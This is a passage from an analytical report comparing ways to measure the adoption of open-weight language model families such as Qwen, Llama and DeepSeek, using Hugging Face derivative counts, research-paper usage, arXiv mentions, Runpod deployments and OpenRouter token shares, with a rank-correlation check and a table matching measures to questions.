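Alibaba's count of Qwen derivatives grew about three times as much as Hugging Face's. If ModelScope explains the whole difference, people must have added about 75,000 to 82,000 derivatives there in seven months, nearly twice as many as on the Hub. That is possible because Qwen is popular among the Chinese developers who use ModelScope. Alibaba may also have started to count more kinds of model, such as derivatives of derivatives or models their publishers had deleted. Nobody outside the company can check, because it has not published a breakdown.

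Hugging Face's count is better to cite because it covers a known site and includes figures for other developers. Google had 82,506 derivatives. Meta had about 58,000, of which about 32,000 came from Llama, going by the ratios in the report. Qwen led by a wide margin even on this smaller count.

### Use in research papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, provides the best evidence of which models researchers use. The study covers 21.3 million full-text articles, published up to June 2026, from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus. Dunivin, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, used software to find the relevant papers:

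1. A dictionary of model names found possible mentions in 339,787 papers.
2. A classifier removed words with another meaning, such as "solar" where it refers to energy and not to a model named SOLAR.
3. A second classifier separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned it.
4. A third removed statements in which authors disclosed that they had used AI to help write the paper.

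This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 onward. Dunivin separated those that used a single model family from those that used several, because a researcher who uses only one family has chosen it over the rest, while someone comparing many models will include Qwen almost automatically.

In the first half of 2026, 7,097 of the 16,125 single-family papers used an open-weight family, and Qwen accounted for 49.9 percent of these:

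| Open-weight family | Single-family papers | Share of open-weight choices | Share of papers using several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3,544 | 49.9% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 1,382 | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 482 | 6.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 311 | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 123 | 1.7% | 12.1% |

OpenAI's GPT models were still the most common choice overall, with 44.2 percent of single-family papers to Qwen's 22.0 percent.

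Qwen's lead depends heavily on researchers in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight family in 2026. For papers with no observed link to China, the figure was 9.2 percent, about half the 18.5 percent that used an open-weight family from elsewhere. The Hub's public counts aren't broken down by country, so they can't show this difference.

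The method has some weaknesses. The classifier for use was right about 89 percent of the time, and a single passage was enough to count a family as used, so one false match could move a paper out of the single-family group. Dunivin also classed whole families as open or closed, so a paper that used one of Alibaba's closed Qwen models through its API would count as an open-weight choice. Papers also come out months after the work, so new models appear in the data late.

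Llama leads in mentions in AI research papers. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) covers 277,735 AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Between July and 24 August 2026, 1.92 percent of new papers named Llama in the title or abstract, and 1.30 percent named Qwen. Llama's share had peaked at 2.66 percent in late 2024.

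An AI system generated this report, which counts mentions of a model whether or not the researchers used it. A paper about a method for making models faster may name Llama in the abstract because readers know it, but mention its tests on Qwen only in the main text. Abstracts may also name software such as llama.cpp, which runs many kinds of model. Dunivin's study is much better evidence of use because it covers the full text and tries to separate use from mention.

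The same service produced the opposite result with a smaller sample. In Keenable's *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* (2026), Qwen had 29.9 percent of model mentions for 2026 and Llama had 17.9 percent. The whole sample had 146 mentions over four years, and the 2026 percentages are consistent with about 20 mentions of Qwen and 12 of Llama. A few more papers could reverse the order, so this result is very weak evidence.

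### Companies and the software that runs models

No independent survey seems to rank open model families by how many companies use them. The nearest substitute is a March 2026 report from Runpod, which rents out graphics chips. It found that Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most widely deployed language model among those its customers run themselves. Daniels (2026), in *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative*, writes that the findings are based on what more than 500,000 developers run, rather than what they say they use.

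Runpod's report is useful evidence because its customers choose and start a model themselves, as Hub users do, but Runpod can see activity after the download. The report also covers a group that OpenRouter misses. Runpod's corrected press release (2026) limits the claim to its own platform, so the claim doesn't cover companies with their own data centres or customers of the largest cloud providers. Runpod also sells the service that the report describes, but it has no obvious reason to favour Qwen over Llama.

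A count of deployments has some of the same problems as a count of downloads. One customer may start a hundred short-lived copies of a small Qwen model, while another keeps a large Llama model running all year. Hours of chip time would better measure how much each model family is used, but they would favour large models.

vLLM, the server software whose tests load many small models, could provide much broader data. By default it sends its developers anonymous information about hardware and model configurations. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* states that the developers will release the data publicly, but no ranking of model families from it seems to exist. Such a ranking would cover vLLM on rented and privately owned servers alike, apart from users who turn the reporting off. It would still need a way to separate the software's own tests from normal use.

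### How far the measures agree

*The ATOM Report* claims that "all available usage data is strongly correlated" with Hugging Face downloads and shows the same trends and a similar distribution. The claim about trends holds up well. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Their share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, and their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 to 72.7 percent in 14 months. Dunivin found that Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026. These sources cover different groups of people, so a fault in the Hub's download counter can't explain the rise.

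Llama has also declined by these measures, though by different amounts. It was still second in total downloads in March 2026 and second among open families in Dunivin's papers, but it had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. Total downloads change slowly because they include old downloads, while a weekly token count drops as soon as developers stop using a model.

The claim is much weaker for the order of the families. *The ATOM Report* gives no correlation coefficient, but one can be calculated for the five families on its main chart. With n families and a difference of d places for each, the formula for a rank correlation is:

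ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

| Family | Rank by OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | Rank by total downloads, 1 January 2026 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Two random orders of five families would agree at least this well about one time in nine, so 0.7 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The correlation also depends on the date. DeepSeek overtook Mistral in total downloads only in the month before 1 January, and with the order from a month earlier the correlation falls to 0.4.

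Five families are too few to establish whether the measures agree, and leaving out Xiaomi makes them appear to agree more than they do. Xiaomi was second in tokens in January 2026 but had very few downloads. That month, Interconnects described adoption of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited, based on downloads. By December, those three companies had four of the top ten places on OpenRouter and Qwen had none.

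Derivative counts match download counts more closely. In Hugging Face's 2026 figures, Qwen is ahead of Google and Google is ahead of Meta by both measures, although Unsloth ranks third as a source of derivatives. This agreement is limited confirmation, because both counts come from the Hub and favour models that people can run on modest hardware. Developers also normally download a base model before training a derivative, which adds to the base model's download count.

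Across all the measures, the leading open families are:

| Measure | Period | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked models | To March 2026 | Qwen | Llama |
| OpenRouter tokens, all open models | November 2024 to November 2025 | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| OpenRouter tokens, monthly top ten | January 2026 | DeepSeek | Xiaomi |
| Derivatives on the Hub | To August 2026 | Qwen | Google |
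| Papers that use one family | January to June 2026 | Qwen | Llama |
| Names in arXiv titles and abstracts | July to 24 August 2026 | Llama | Qwen |
| Models that Runpod customers run | March 2026 | Qwen | Probably Llama |

Qwen is first or second on every line except the monthly top ten, and no other family comes close. Calling Qwen the most widely adopted open family is reasonable if "widely" refers to the range of people who download, modify and study it. The evidence doesn't support calling it the most used by volume of text, at least among developers who rent models. Nobody has measured how much text people process on their own machines, where Qwen is probably strongest.

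### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the question:

| Question | Best available measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which open models process the most text for developers who rent them? | Token share on OpenRouter | Covers one service, and free offers distort it |
| Which makers' models do those developers call most often? | Request share on OpenRouter | Includes closed models |
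| Which family do people build on? | New derivatives each month, by base-model label | Spam, missing labels and private models |
| Which open family do researchers choose? | Dunivin's single-family papers | Publication delay and classification errors |
| Which models do people install on personal computers? | Ollama pulls | Covers one program and includes repeated pulls |
| Which models do companies run on rented servers? | Runpod's deployment ranking | One vendor's customers |
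| Is a new model popular for its size? | The Relative Adoption Metric | Includes automated downloads |
| Are people downloading more Qwen models than last year? | Downloads from one source with an unchanged list of models | Automated requests may have grown too |
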